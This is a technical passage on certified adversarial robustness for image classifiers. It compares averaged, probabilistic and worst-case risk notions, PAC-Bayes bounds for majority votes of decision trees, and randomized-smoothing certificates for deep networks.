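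This loss also depends only on p, so simple inequalities relate its risk to the risks above. By Markov's inequality, the probabilistically robust risk is at most the averaged risk divided by ρ. An averaged-max certificate gives a smaller factor. If p > ρ, at least one of k draws produces an error with probability above 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.01 and k = 100. The probabilistically robust risk at 1% is therefore at most 1.58 times the averaged-max risk with 100 draws.

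Robey and colleagues prove that this tolerance can remove most of the increase in risk from requiring robustness. They consider two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier and uniform noise in an ℓ2 ball whose radius is smaller than the distance from the origin to the class means. For any fixed ρ > 0, the best probabilistically robust risk exceeds the best possible clean risk by an amount of order 1/√d, which vanishes in high dimension. The excess does not vanish at ρ = 0. They take this as evidence that worst-case training is too conservative.

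The geometry of the ball allows a less favourable interpretation. A linear classifier meets the tolerance at a point exactly when the decision boundary is far enough away to cut off at most a share ρ of the ball. For ρ = 0.01, that minimum distance is about 0.083ε in 784 dimensions and 0.042ε in 3,072. For such a classifier, being right on 99% of a ball of radius ε is therefore equivalent to worst-case robustness at a radius about 12 or 24 times smaller, respectively. The penalty vanishes as the dimension grows because the requirement becomes weaker.

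Their experiments show the same trade-off. For training, they replace the threshold with a smoother quantity, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, estimated from random samples. On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified at least 99% of perturbations for 88.6% of test images, compared with 82.3% for a network trained with PGD. Under a PGD attack, however, their network's accuracy was 0.71%, compared with 47.1% for the PGD-trained network.

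Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, move between the extremes with an exponent instead of a tolerance. For a loss ℓ and a number q ≥ 1, they take

( average over v of ℓ(f(x + v), y)^q )^(1/q)

and average it over the examples. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average over random perturbations. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and for a smooth loss the limit is the worst case. With the 0–1 loss, the expression is p^(1/q), which tends to 1 for every example with p > 0, however small p is. Perturbations with probability zero still don't count.

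When q is large, the search problem returns because the average depends on rare, high-loss perturbations that random sampling seldom finds. Rice and colleagues instead use a Markov chain, which takes random steps from one perturbation to the next. It begins with plain noise and increasingly favours high-loss perturbations. For a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, random sampling estimated a loss of 1.2 and the chain estimated 5.0, while PGD reached 18.1.

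The table compares the notions on the linear example in 784 dimensions, for a correctly classified point at three distances from the boundary. The ramp loss in the fifth row replaces the jump at ρ with a straight line.

| Loss on one example | Formula | 0.05ε | 0.1ε | 0.2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | p | 0.08 | 0.0025 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Averaged-max, k = 100 | 1 − (1 − p)^k | above 0.999 | 0.22 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
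| Probabilistic, ρ = 0.01 | 1 if p > ρ, else 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| q-norm of the 0–1 loss, q = 10 | p^(1/q) | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Ramp, ρ = 0.01 | min(p/ρ, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Worst case | 1 if any allowed v errs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All these losses lie between 0 and 1, so in principle the kl bound applies to each. Computing the training term still requires estimating p for every network and example.

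### What can be learned under each notion

A relaxed risk might also be easier to learn from data than worst-case risk. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ordinary error, a finite VC dimension guarantees that, given enough examples, the classifier with the lowest training error has nearly the lowest risk in the class. This guarantee fails for worst-case risk. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, construct a class of VC dimension 1 for which every proper learning rule fails. A proper rule must return a classifier from the class itself, as gradient descent on a fixed architecture does.

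Robey and colleagues report that probabilistic robustness avoids the problem, but their theorem shows only that it needs far fewer examples for at least one class. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) prove that for every tolerance ρ, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper rule can learn under this notion, even with uniform noise in an ordinary norm ball.

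Their construction starts with m points whose balls do not overlap, and one classifier for each subset of the points. In every ball, all the classifiers err on a common region covering exactly a share ρ of the ball. Each classifier also errs on a tiny region of its own in the balls of its subset, so it exceeds the tolerance on exactly those points. The losses therefore form every possible pattern on the m points, although the classifiers themselves cannot label any two points in all four ways. For any sample size, a version of this construction makes every proper learning rule return, with probability at least 1/7, a classifier with risk above 1/8, even though the class contains one with zero risk.

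The sharp threshold causes the failure, because a tiny region can change the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues show that if the loss is a function of p with bounded slope, minimizing the training error works for every class of finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the slope. The ramp loss has slope 1/ρ in p, so at ρ = 0.01 it needs about 10,000 times as many examples as the averaged loss. For the averaged-max loss, counting arguments give a milder penalty of about log k, because k draws per example only multiply the number of points to label by k.

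They also obtain guarantees for the threshold itself by comparing the learner with a stricter standard. A rule that minimizes training error at a tolerance ρ* < ρ has risk at ρ close to the best risk in the class at ρ*. Likewise, a rule that minimizes the exact worst-case training error has probabilistic risk close to the best worst-case risk in the class, for any ρ > 0 and any noise distribution on the ball. Ideal adversarial training would thus protect against all random perturbations in the ball at once, though PGD only approximates it.

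These results give the number of examples that suffices in principle. They do not produce useful certificates for deep networks because that number grows in proportion to the VC dimension, which for modern architectures is usually far larger than the training set.

### Matching the risk to the threat

For sensor noise, the averaged risk is the right target, with ω equal to the measured noise distribution. A worst-case risk may not make sense here because, as Rice and colleagues point out, the worst perturbation under Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily far from the input. The main danger is a wrong noise model, since real cameras also produce glare and blur, which are nothing like independent noise in each pixel. By the same total variation argument as before, if the true noise distribution is within 0.02 of the assumed one for every image, the averaged risk is off by at most 0.02. Here both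 distributions are independent of the classifier, but the distance between them is still difficult to estimate in high dimension.

The averaged-max risk fits better when a device takes repeated measurements and a single mistake does damage. With an error probability of p = 0.0025 per frame and independent noise, the chance of at least one error in 30 frames is about 7%. Probabilistic robustness is suitable when each input has to be reliable. An averaged risk of 1% could mean that every input fails 1% of the time or that 1% of inputs always fail. With ρ = 0.02, the probabilistically robust risk is 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

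Raman and colleagues call an attacker who guesses at random a lazy adversary, and the averaged-max risk corresponds to k such guesses without feedback. At distance 0.2ε in the linear example, random guessing needs about 90 million tries for an even chance of success, while an adaptive attacker who knows the gradient needs one step. Only the robust risk covers the adaptive attacker. Averaging over noise centred on the output of an attack comes closer to covering this attacker, but it assumes that the attacker will use a similar attack, and Mustafa and colleagues call knowing the attack strategy a strong assumption. Randomized smoothing obtains a worst-case guarantee from an average over random noise, but only for the smoothed classifier, not for the original network.

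## PAC-Bayes bounds on the averaged risk

Viallard and colleagues prove one PAC-Bayes theorem for the averaged risk and one for the averaged-max risk, and then train classifiers by minimizing the bounds.

Their setting is binary classification with labels −1 and +1. The posterior Q is a distribution over voters, which are functions h whose output lies between −1 and +1, and the majority vote returns the sign of the average output. On a perturbed example (x + v, y), a voter has the linear loss

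½(1 − y·h(x + v)),

which is 0 for a confident right answer, 1 for a confident wrong answer and ½ for an output of zero. As with the worst-case loss, the vote's averaged risk is at most twice the averaged linear loss, and the factor of two also holds for the averaged-max risk. All the bounds on the vote reported below include this factor.

### Why k copies of an example count once

Drawing k perturbations from the distribution ω for each of the n training examples gives nk perturbed examples. The bound must account for dependence among them, because the k copies of each training example share the same image.

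Suppose the voters always fail on half of all images, whatever the perturbation, and never fail on the other half. With 5,000 images and 100 perturbations each, there are 500,000 losses, but the 100 losses for any one image are equal. The training error therefore has a standard error of √(0.25/5,000) ≈ 0.007, ten times what 500,000 independent losses would give.

Let L(Q) be the linear loss averaged over unseen examples, perturbations and voters, and let L̂(Q) be its average over the nk perturbed training examples. The theorem of Viallard and colleagues for the averaged risk is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples and perturbations, for all posteriors at once,

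kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ) ] / n.

The number of perturbations k does not appear in the bound. The proof uses a chromatic PAC-Bayes bound, which Liva Ralaivola and colleagues developed in 2010 for data that are not independent. Each loss is a point in a graph, and a line joins two points if their losses depend on each other. A colouring gives joined points different colours, so losses of the same colour are independent. The fewer colours the graph needs, the closer the data are to an independent sample.

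With N losses and a graph that needs χ colours (strictly, χ is the fractional chromatic number, a refinement of this count), the chromatic bound is

kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ (χ/N) · [ KL(Q‖P) + ln( (N + χ)/(δχ) ) ].

Here the graph consists of n separate clusters, one per example, each with k points that are all joined to one another. Each cluster needs k colours, and the same colours can be reused across clusters, so χ = k. Substituting N = nk cancels k everywhere and gives the theorem.

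For this graph, the argument reduces to a few steps.

1. Give the jth copy of every example the colour j. Each colour then contains n independent losses.
2. For one voter fixed in advance, let L̂ⱼ be the average loss within colour j. The quantity exp(n · kl(L̂ⱼ ‖ risk)) has an average of at most n + 1, as it would for ordinary data.
3. The voter's overall training loss is the average of the L̂ⱼ. Since kl is convex in its first argument and the exponential function is convex and increasing, the same limit n + 1 holds for the overall loss.
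4. The change from prior to posterior and Markov's inequality then work as in the kl bound for clean risk.

Viallard and colleagues use the chromatic bound because the perturbed examples are not independent. A shorter approach is to average the k losses of each example first. For a fixed voter, this gives n independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is the averaged linear risk, so Maurer's version of the kl bound applies directly. Maurer's version also replaces ln((n + 1)/δ) with the smaller ln(2√n/δ).

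A larger k makes L̂(Q) a less noisy estimate of the average over ω, but it requires k evaluations per voter and example and provides no information about images outside the sample. The proof does not use the condition that the perturbations lie in a ball.

### The averaged-max bound and its disagreement term

The averaged-max risk takes the maximum over the k draws outside the average over voters, so the kl bound does not cover it directly, just as it does not cover an attacker who commits before the weights are drawn. Viallard and colleagues therefore bound a larger risk, which takes the maximum over the k draws separately for each voter.

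For a fixed voter, the largest linear loss among the k perturbations of an example is one number between 0 and 1, and these numbers are independent across examples. Let Ŵ(Q) be their average over the training examples and over voters drawn from Q. Let A(Q) be the averaged-max version of the linear loss, which applies the same worst draw to the whole vote. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

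A(Q) ≤ Ŵ(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / (2n) ).

The second form of the theorem replaces Ŵ(Q) with the vote's own training loss Â(Q) and a penalty for disagreement:

A(Q) ≤ Â(Q) + D(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / (2n) ).

D(Q) is the average, over voters and examples, of the total variation distance between two distributions on the k perturbations drawn for each example. For the i-th example and voter h, the first distribution puts all its probability on v, the perturbation that gives h its largest loss. The second, πᵢ, can be any distribution that does not depend on the voter. The distance between them is 1 − πᵢ(v). The best choice of πᵢ puts all its probability on the perturbation that is worst for the largest share of the posterior, so D(Q) measures how much the voters differ in their worst perturbations.

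For example, suppose there are five equally weighted voters, and for a given image three do worst at v₁, one at v₂ and one at v₃. With πᵢ concentrated on v₁, the distance is 0 for three voters and 1 for the other two, so the average is 0.4. After doubling, this term adds 0.8 to that image's share of the bound on the vote. If all five did worst at v₁, it would add nothing.

The penalty can be large even when the choice of perturbation hardly changes any voter's loss, because the total variation distance ignores how much the losses differ. Suppose that each voter's loss on 100 slightly different perturbations ranges from 0.010 to 0.011, and each voter has its maximum at a different perturbation. The distance is then close to 1.

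Voters that output only −1 or +1 largely avoid this problem. Viallard and colleagues obtain them by taking the sign of each real-valued voter. If none of the 100 perturbations changes such a voter's output, all 100 tie for worst, and the proof allows any of them to represent the maximum. Only voters whose output flips on some draws can contribute to D(Q).

Viallard and colleagues introduce the second form as easier to optimize, since the first requires every voter's loss on every perturbation. But computing Â(Q) exactly also requires every voter's output on every perturbation, because the vote averages those outputs. The second form is never tighter than the first, and it is useful mainly because it separates the vote's vulnerability from the voters' disagreement.

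### Training the voters and their weights

The experiments use differentiable decision trees, not deep networks. Each node computes a weighted sum of a random half of the pixels and converts it into a probability of sending the image left, where an ordinary decision tree would use a yes-or-no test. Each leaf has a learned score between −1 and +1, and the tree outputs the expected score. The output therefore changes smoothly with the image and the weights, so gradients can be used both to construct attacks and to train the tree.

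The algorithm splits the training data into about 7,000 examples for the prior and exactly 5,000 for the bound, and has two steps.

1. On the 7,000 examples, it trains the trees and the prior's weights on them together. For each batch, it attacks the current majority vote and then lowers the linear loss on the attacked images. After each of 20 epochs, it measures the linear loss on an attacked version of the other 5,000 examples, and it keeps the epoch with the lowest loss.
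2. It then freezes the trees and learns only the posterior, which is a new set of weights on the same trees. For each batch of the 5,000 examples, it attacks the current vote and updates the posterior to lower the bound itself. Again it runs 20 epochs and keeps the one with the lowest bound.

Step 1 uses the 5,000 examples to pick the epoch, so the prior depends on the data in the bound, which the theorem does not allow. Viallard and colleagues fix this with a union bound, applying the theorem to each of the 20 candidate priors with failure probability δ/20 so that all 20 statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This adds ln 20 ≈ 3 to the numerator, which increases the right-hand side of the kl bound by 0.0006 when n = 5,000.

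Freezing the trees also keeps the KL divergence small. The prior and posterior are now distributions over a finite list of trees, so the divergence depends only on how the posterior reweights that list. If the prior gave equal weight to 100 trees, the divergence would be at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for any posterior. The learned prior isn't exactly uniform, but the divergence stays far below that of a typical Gaussian posterior over network weights, because it doesn't include the weights inside each tree.

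During training, the algorithm draws one new perturbation each time an example comes up. With k = 1 there is only one candidate for the worst perturbation, so D(Q) is zero and training does not minimize it. The attacks also leave out the sign function on the voters' outputs because it has no useful gradient, so the vote PGD attacks is not exactly the one whose errors the experiments count.

### The attack distribution

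Computing the bounds requires a distribution ω for every image. Viallard and colleagues use the attack-centred noise described in the previous section. They run PGD against the majority vote under the prior, with 20 steps of length ε/20, and separately add each of 100 draws of uniform noise (at most 0.01 per pixel) to the result, which gives k = 100 perturbations per image.

A second distribution is built in the same way from IFGSM, a similar attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps without PGD's random start. The radius ε is 1 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The same procedure applies to the test images.

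The attack targets the prior because the theorem requires ω to be fixed before the 5,000 examples are seen. An attack on the prior meets this condition, up to the union bound. An attack on the posterior would not, because the perturbation of each image would depend on all the other images through the learned weights, and the losses of a fixed voter would no longer be independent.

The certificate therefore bounds the vote's error under PGD attacks on the prior with small added noise. Viallard and colleagues call their setting white-box, meaning the attacker knows the voters, the prior and the posterior. But such an attacker can target the posterior's vote directly, and the theorem does not bound the vote's error under that attack.

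The difference between the two attacks depends on how far the posterior has moved from the prior. By Pinsker's inequality, the average outputs of the prior's vote and the posterior's vote differ by at most √(2·KL) on any input. With a divergence of 0.02, they differ by at most 0.2, so a perturbation cannot fool the posterior's vote if it leaves the prior's vote correct with an average output more than 0.2 from zero. With a divergence of 2, the limit is 2, which is the full range of the outputs, so the bound rules out no perturbations.

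### Results on six binary tasks

The experiments use three tasks from MNIST (1 against 7, 4 against 9, 5 against 6) and three from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. Each test set has around 2,000 images, and δ is 0.05. The table shows results for 1 against 7 with sign voters, an ℓ2 radius of 1 and the PGD-based distribution at test time. The PGD error column gives the error under PGD without added noise for the classifier trained with the averaged-risk bound.

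| Perturbations in training | PGD error | Averaged risk | Its bound | Averaged-max risk | Its bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.577 | 0.325 | 0.801 |
| Uniform noise only | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.531 |
| IFGSM plus noise | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.184 |
| PGD plus noise | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.143 |

Training on PGD-based perturbations cuts both risks by a factor of about 13 compared with no defence. The error on clean images rises only from 0.005 to 0.006.

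In the last row, the bound of 0.065 on the averaged risk is about three times the measured 0.021. The bound is 0.0325 before doubling. The logarithmic term alone, including the union bound, is 14.5/5,000 = 0.0029, so the training loss can be at most about 0.020. The doubled training loss accounts for at most 0.040 of the bound, and the complexity term for at least 0.025. Wrongly using 500,000 as the number of independent examples would have given a bound of about 0.042 for the same training loss.

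The averaged-max bound is looser partly because it uses the square-root form. With 5,000 examples, 20 candidate priors, zero KL divergence and zero training error, the doubled bound would still be 0.066. For the classifier in the last row, the first form of the theorem gives 0.137 and the second gives 0.143. The underlying kl inequality also holds for this risk, since the worst losses are independent across examples, and using it instead of the square-root form would lower the 0.137 to below 0.10.

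Real-valued voters give similar risks but a very different second bound. In the last row, their averaged-max risk is 0.028. The first form of the theorem bounds it by 0.136, but the second form gives a vacuous 1.389. The two forms differ only in how they account for the voters' worst perturbations, so D(Q) must be at least 0.63 here. The value of 1.389 reflects the crude last step of the proof, since the first form gives a bound about a tenth as large for the same classifier.

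The other tasks are harder. This table reports results for sign voters with PGD-based perturbations in both training and testing, again with an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Task | Averaged risk | Its bound | Averaged-max risk | Its bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 7 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| 5 against 6 | 0.045 | 0.157 | 0.055 | 0.227 |
| Top against pullover | 0.077 | 0.203 | 0.081 | 0.279 |
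| Sandal against ankle boot | 0.086 | 0.227 | 0.096 | 0.299 |
| 4 against 9 | 0.111 | 0.360 | 0.129 | 0.442 |
| Coat against shirt | 0.306 | 0.768 | 0.319 | 0.847 |

All the bounds are below 1, but those for coats and shirts exceed 0.5, the expected error of random guessing on a binary task. Results for the ℓ∞ norm follow the same pattern. On 1 against 7, the averaged risk is 0.013 with a bound of 0.046.

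### When PGD finds fewer errors than random noise

In the first row of the first table, the undefended vote errs on 24.5% of test images under plain PGD, while the averaged risk is 26.3%. This looks like a contradiction, because the robust risk is never below the averaged risk. The row is also an exception to Viallard and colleagues' statement that, with sign voters, the error under the classical attack is always worse than the averaged risk.

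The proven ordering applies to the true worst-case error, but 0.245 is only the error that one run of PGD found. If all the noisy perturbations lie in the ball, an image contributes at most 1 to the averaged risk, and contributes nothing unless some allowed perturbation fools the vote. The true robust error on these test images is then at least 0.263, so PGD missed a harmful perturbation on at least 1.8% of them, or about 36 images in 2,000. A small test set can't explain the reversal, because the ordering holds for each image.

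PGD was limited in two ways here. Its 20 steps of length ε/20 cover a distance of at most ε, so from a random start in the ball it may be unable to reach the far side. It also follows the gradient of the smooth vote, which omits the sign functions, while the error count uses the sign vote. The attack may therefore stop just short of the point where enough sign voters flip, and the small noise can then push the image past that point.

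The noise may also push some perturbations out of the ball, and the ordering at radius 1 is then not guaranteed. In 784 dimensions the noise typically has length 0.16 and is nearly perpendicular to the PGD perturbation, so a perturbation of length 1 would grow to about 1.013, and the argument above would apply at that radius. Under the ℓ∞ norm a perturbation can grow proportionally more, from 0.1 to 0.11.

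### Attacks that exceed the certificate

Viallard and colleagues conclude from their main results that the bounds also give non-vacuous guarantees on the classical adversarial risk, because the PGD and IFGSM errors stay below the bounds. This was observed only in those runs. The theorem bounds a quantity smaller than the robust risk, so it can't rule out that a stronger attack would produce an error above the bound.

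The paper's supplementary results contain counterexamples, in which the error under an ordinary attack exceeds the bound on the averaged risk. For 4 against 9 with an ℓ2 radius of 1, sign voters and only uniform noise in training, the averaged risk under IFGSM plus noise is 0.128 and its bound is 0.316, but the same vote misclassifies 44.2% of the test images under plain IFGSM. Without any defence, the bound is 0.387 and the IFGSM error is 0.447. With uniform-noise training, the IFGSM error also exceeds the bound for sandals against boots (0.326 and 0.273) and, barely, for 5 against 6 (0.122 and 0.119). Each bound is still correct for its own perturbation distribution. No such case occurs when the training perturbations match the ones at test time, probably because the vote then has fewer weak points that a different attack could exploit.

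A held-out test would give a smaller certificate. If the vote uses only the prior's weights, the 5,000 examples affect training only through the choice among 20 epochs. If the vote's averaged error on them is 0.021, a single-classifier bound, which needs no factor of two, gives about 0.029, compared with 0.065 for PAC-Bayes. Since this vote is fixed, ω may also be an attack on the deployed classifier itself, though the guarantee would still cover only that attack.

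PAC-Bayes lets the 5,000 examples also train the posterior, but here the posterior only reweights trees that are already trained. Viallard and colleagues ran a baseline with just the first step and ordinary PGD. With sign voters, the baseline's PGD error is 0.027 on 1 against 7 and 0.136 on 4 against 9, compared with 0.028 and 0.148 for the full algorithm. On coats against shirts, the full algorithm does better, with an error of 0.389 compared with 0.453. They call the results similar overall, which suggests that the second step adds a certificate but little robustness.

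Part of the gap to the held-out bound comes from the factor of two. Viallard and colleagues suggest replacing it with bounds that account for the voters' diversity. One candidate uses the tandem loss, the probability that two independently drawn voters are both wrong. When the vote errs, voters with at least half of the posterior's weight are wrong, so two draws are both wrong with probability at least ¼. The vote's risk is therefore at most four times the tandem loss. If each voter errs on 2% of perturbed images independently of the others, this bound is 0.0016, compared with 0.04 from the factor of two. If they all err on the same images, it is 0.08, which is worse than 0.04.

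### From trees to networks

The two theorems allow voters other than trees. A neural network with one output between −1 and +1 is a valid voter, and the posterior could be a Gaussian over its weights. The KL divergence would then cover all the weights. With 5,000 examples and the tree experiment's training loss of 0.020, a divergence of 1,000 would raise the bound on the vote from 0.065 to about 0.49. The attack targets the prior's vote, which would have to be approximated by sampling, and the training loss would need a correction for the finite number of weight draws.

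A finite ensemble of networks avoids most of this. One could train the networks on a separate part of the data, as with the trees, and learn only their voting weights. The divergence would stay small, but the certificate would be close to a held-out test of the trained networks. García-Pérez and colleagues raise the same objection to data-dependent priors.

Later work by Mustafa and colleagues certifies deep networks but returns to the worst-case risk. Guillaume Vidot, who worked on the original paper while at Airbus, examines what it would take to certify aircraft systems that contain machine learning in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), using the same tree experiments. In its first guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for both verified robustness and guarantees of generalization, and Vidot presents the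 PAC-Bayes bounds as a way to provide the generalization guarantees. In a tutorial at the learning theory conference COLT, Morvant and Viallard (2025) use robustness as a case study for algorithms that train a model by minimizing its own bound.

Vidot also notes that the small perturbations covered by robustness verifiers are not necessarily meaningful, and that weather may matter more for images taken from an aircraft. The averaged-risk theorem can handle weather, since it allows any random change to the image whose distribution does not depend on the data used in the bound. If ω were a realistic random model of haze, the certificate would bound the error rate in haze.

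## Robust-risk certificates from randomized smoothing

A PAC-Bayes certificate for the robust risk of a deep network requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss of every sampled network on every training example. An attack gives only a lower bound, and exact verifiers are too slow for millions of network-example pairs. Mustafa and colleagues get the upper bound from randomized smoothing, which turns each network into a classifier whose stability can be proved by counting its outputs under random noise.

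### How noise gives a worst-case guarantee

Take any classifier f and add Gaussian noise z, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to its input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f outputs most often under this noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[ f(x + z) = c ].

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved a first robustness guarantee for such classifiers, and Bai Li and colleagues a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the output probabilities can guarantee. Suppose f returns class A with probability at least pA and any other class with probability at most pB, where pA ≥ pB. Then g returns A at every point x + v with

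‖v‖ < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The proof bounds how badly f could behave at x + v, given only its behaviour around x.

1. Fix a perturbation v. Among all classifiers that return A with probability at least pA around x, look for the one that returns A least often around x + v.
2. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best statistical test between two distributions, this worst classifier is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to v.
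3. Along v the noise has standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving by v brings the point closer by ‖v‖, and A keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖/σ).
4. By the same reasoning, any rival class has a probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖v‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖/σ exceeds Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖v‖/σ, which rearranges to the radius above.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. At a distance of 0.32, class A still has a probability of at least 0.74, and at 0.64 this lower bound falls to 0.5.

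The proof depends on f only through these probabilities, so f can be a network of any size. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property. The radius is also tight when pA + pB ≤ 1, meaning that for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same pA and pB changes its smoothed prediction.

Smoothing can detect nearby boundaries because its noise is much longer than the noise in the earlier linear example. There, the noise stayed inside the ball of radius ε, so its component towards the boundary was only about 0.036ε, and it almost never found a boundary that an attacker reached in one step. On a CIFAR-10 image, smoothing noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64, and its component in any single direction is comparable to the perturbation. A nearby boundary in any direction therefore lowers pA.

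Smoothing requires f to classify very noisy images, which conventional training does not include. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy copies, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that smoothing still typically needs such training to give nontrivial guarantees. More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 with σ = 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 67% to 44%.

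### Estimating the radius by sampling

pA cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called CERTIFY. The algorithm first draws a small batch of noisy copies of the input (100 in their experiments) to guess the leading class A. It then draws N fresh copies, counts how often f returns A, and computes a lower confidence limit p̲A that exceeds pA with probability at most α. Reusing the first batch would bias the count towards the class that happened to win there. If p̲A is above one half, CERTIFY returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲A). Otherwise it abstains.

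This simple version sets pB = 1 − pA, as if one other class received all the remaining probability. *Position* (2025) gives the radius with separate confidence limits for the two most likely classes. If class A has probability 0.6 and the next most likely class has 0.1, the two-sided radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38, compared with 0.13 for the simple version.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all N copies agree, the lower confidence limit is only α^(1/N). With N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.9993, which caps the radius at 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to 1.9. The cap is proportional to σ, so at σ = 0.25 and N = 10,000 it is 0.8.

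The deployed classifier has to sample too. Cohen and colleagues' procedure returns the most frequent class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant and abstains otherwise. It returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. But an attacker can make it abstain most of the time by pushing the probability of A to just above one half while staying within the certified radius. A certificate for g does not count these abstentions as errors.

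One remedy is to certify a margin by requiring A to keep a probability of at least 0.6. This shortens the radius by 0.25σ, from 0.64 to 0.51 in the example above, but with 1,000 noisy copies per prediction, the classifier would then abstain only about once in a thousand predictions. The operator must also draw the noise after the attacker has chosen the input. If the attacker knows the random seed, the classifier is effectively a deterministic function, which the theorem does not cover.

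### The certified loss

Let g_w be the smoothed version of the network with weights w. The certified loss at radius ε is 0 if g_w(x) = y and the radius from Cohen and colleagues' theorem is at least ε. Otherwise it is 1.

The certified loss is never below the worst-case loss ℓ_ε of the smoothed network. If the certified loss is 1, this is trivial. If it is 0, the network predicts y at x, and the theorem guarantees the same prediction for every perturbation shorter than ε, so no attack succeeds and ℓ_ε is also 0. (Mustafa and colleagues leave the boundary of the ball out of the attacker's choices, because the theorem permits a tie there.)

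Since the inequality holds for every network and every example, it also holds for averages over both. The certified loss takes only the values 0 and 1, so the kl bound applies to it. Writing Ĉ(Q) for the certified error on the n training examples, averaged over the posterior, we get with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

R_ε(Q) ≤ certified risk of Q ≤ kl⁻¹( Ĉ(Q), [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n ).

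The middle quantity is the share of unseen inputs on which a smoothed network drawn from the posterior is wrong or its prediction cannot be certified as stable at radius ε, so the theorem also predicts how often certification will fail after deployment. In the 2023 workshop version, Mustafa and colleagues applied PAC-Bayes to the adversarial loss and then replaced its training term with the certified one. This gives the same numerical bound but does not bound the certified risk.

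Smoothing also counters the effect of weight noise, which makes even linear models easier to attack. When the input moves by v, the value Φ⁻¹(Pr[f(x + z) = A]) changes by at most ‖v‖/σ, whatever the weights are. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that this limit makes it easier to find a posterior whose networks are nearly all robust.

The certificate covers a classifier that draws one set of weights from Q and then smooths over input noise, and it holds even if the attacker knows the weights. One could also draw fresh weights for each noisy copy and let all the copies vote, since Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows f to be random. However, the certified loss of that joint vote is not an average of the losses of single networks, so this proof does not bound its risk. Jin and colleagues bound the risk of a smoothed majority vote with a different proof, based on margins.

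### Computing the training term

The certified training error averages over the posterior, so it also has to be estimated. Mustafa and colleagues draw M = 300 weight vectors and run CERTIFY for each of them on each training example, with 100 noisy copies for the guess and N = 10,000 for the count. An example counts as an error for a network if

- the guessed class is wrong,
- the lower limit for pA is at most one half, or
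- σΦ⁻¹(pA) is below ε.

Let Ĉ_M be the resulting share of errors among the nM pairs. Three things separate it from a bound on the robust risk.

Some of the confidence limits will be too high, and each such mistake can hide an error. The probability of a mistake is at most α for each pair, and the mistakes are independent because each pair has its own noise. By Bernstein's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ″ their share is at most

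a = α + √( 2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ″) / (nM) ) + ln(1/δ″)/(3nM).

With α = 0.001, δ″ = 0.01 and 4.5 million pairs, a is about 0.00105, so this correction is negligible.

The 300 networks are also only a sample from the posterior, which requires an inner kl inversion with failure probability δ′. Finally, the n examples are a sample from the population, which the PAC-Bayes step covers. Together, with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ − δ″,

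R_ε(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹( Ĉ_M + a, ln(2/δ′)/M ), [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n ).

Mustafa and colleagues set all three failure probabilities to 0.01, so each certificate holds with probability at least 97%.

### Why the number of weight draws is the right divisor

The 2024 paper gives two versions of this formula. The theorem in the main text divides ln(2/δ′) by n, the number of examples, and omits the leading α from a. The appendix restatement divides by the number of weight draws and includes α. The appendix proof divides by n again, as does the lemma used in that proof, even though the lemma averages M coin tosses.

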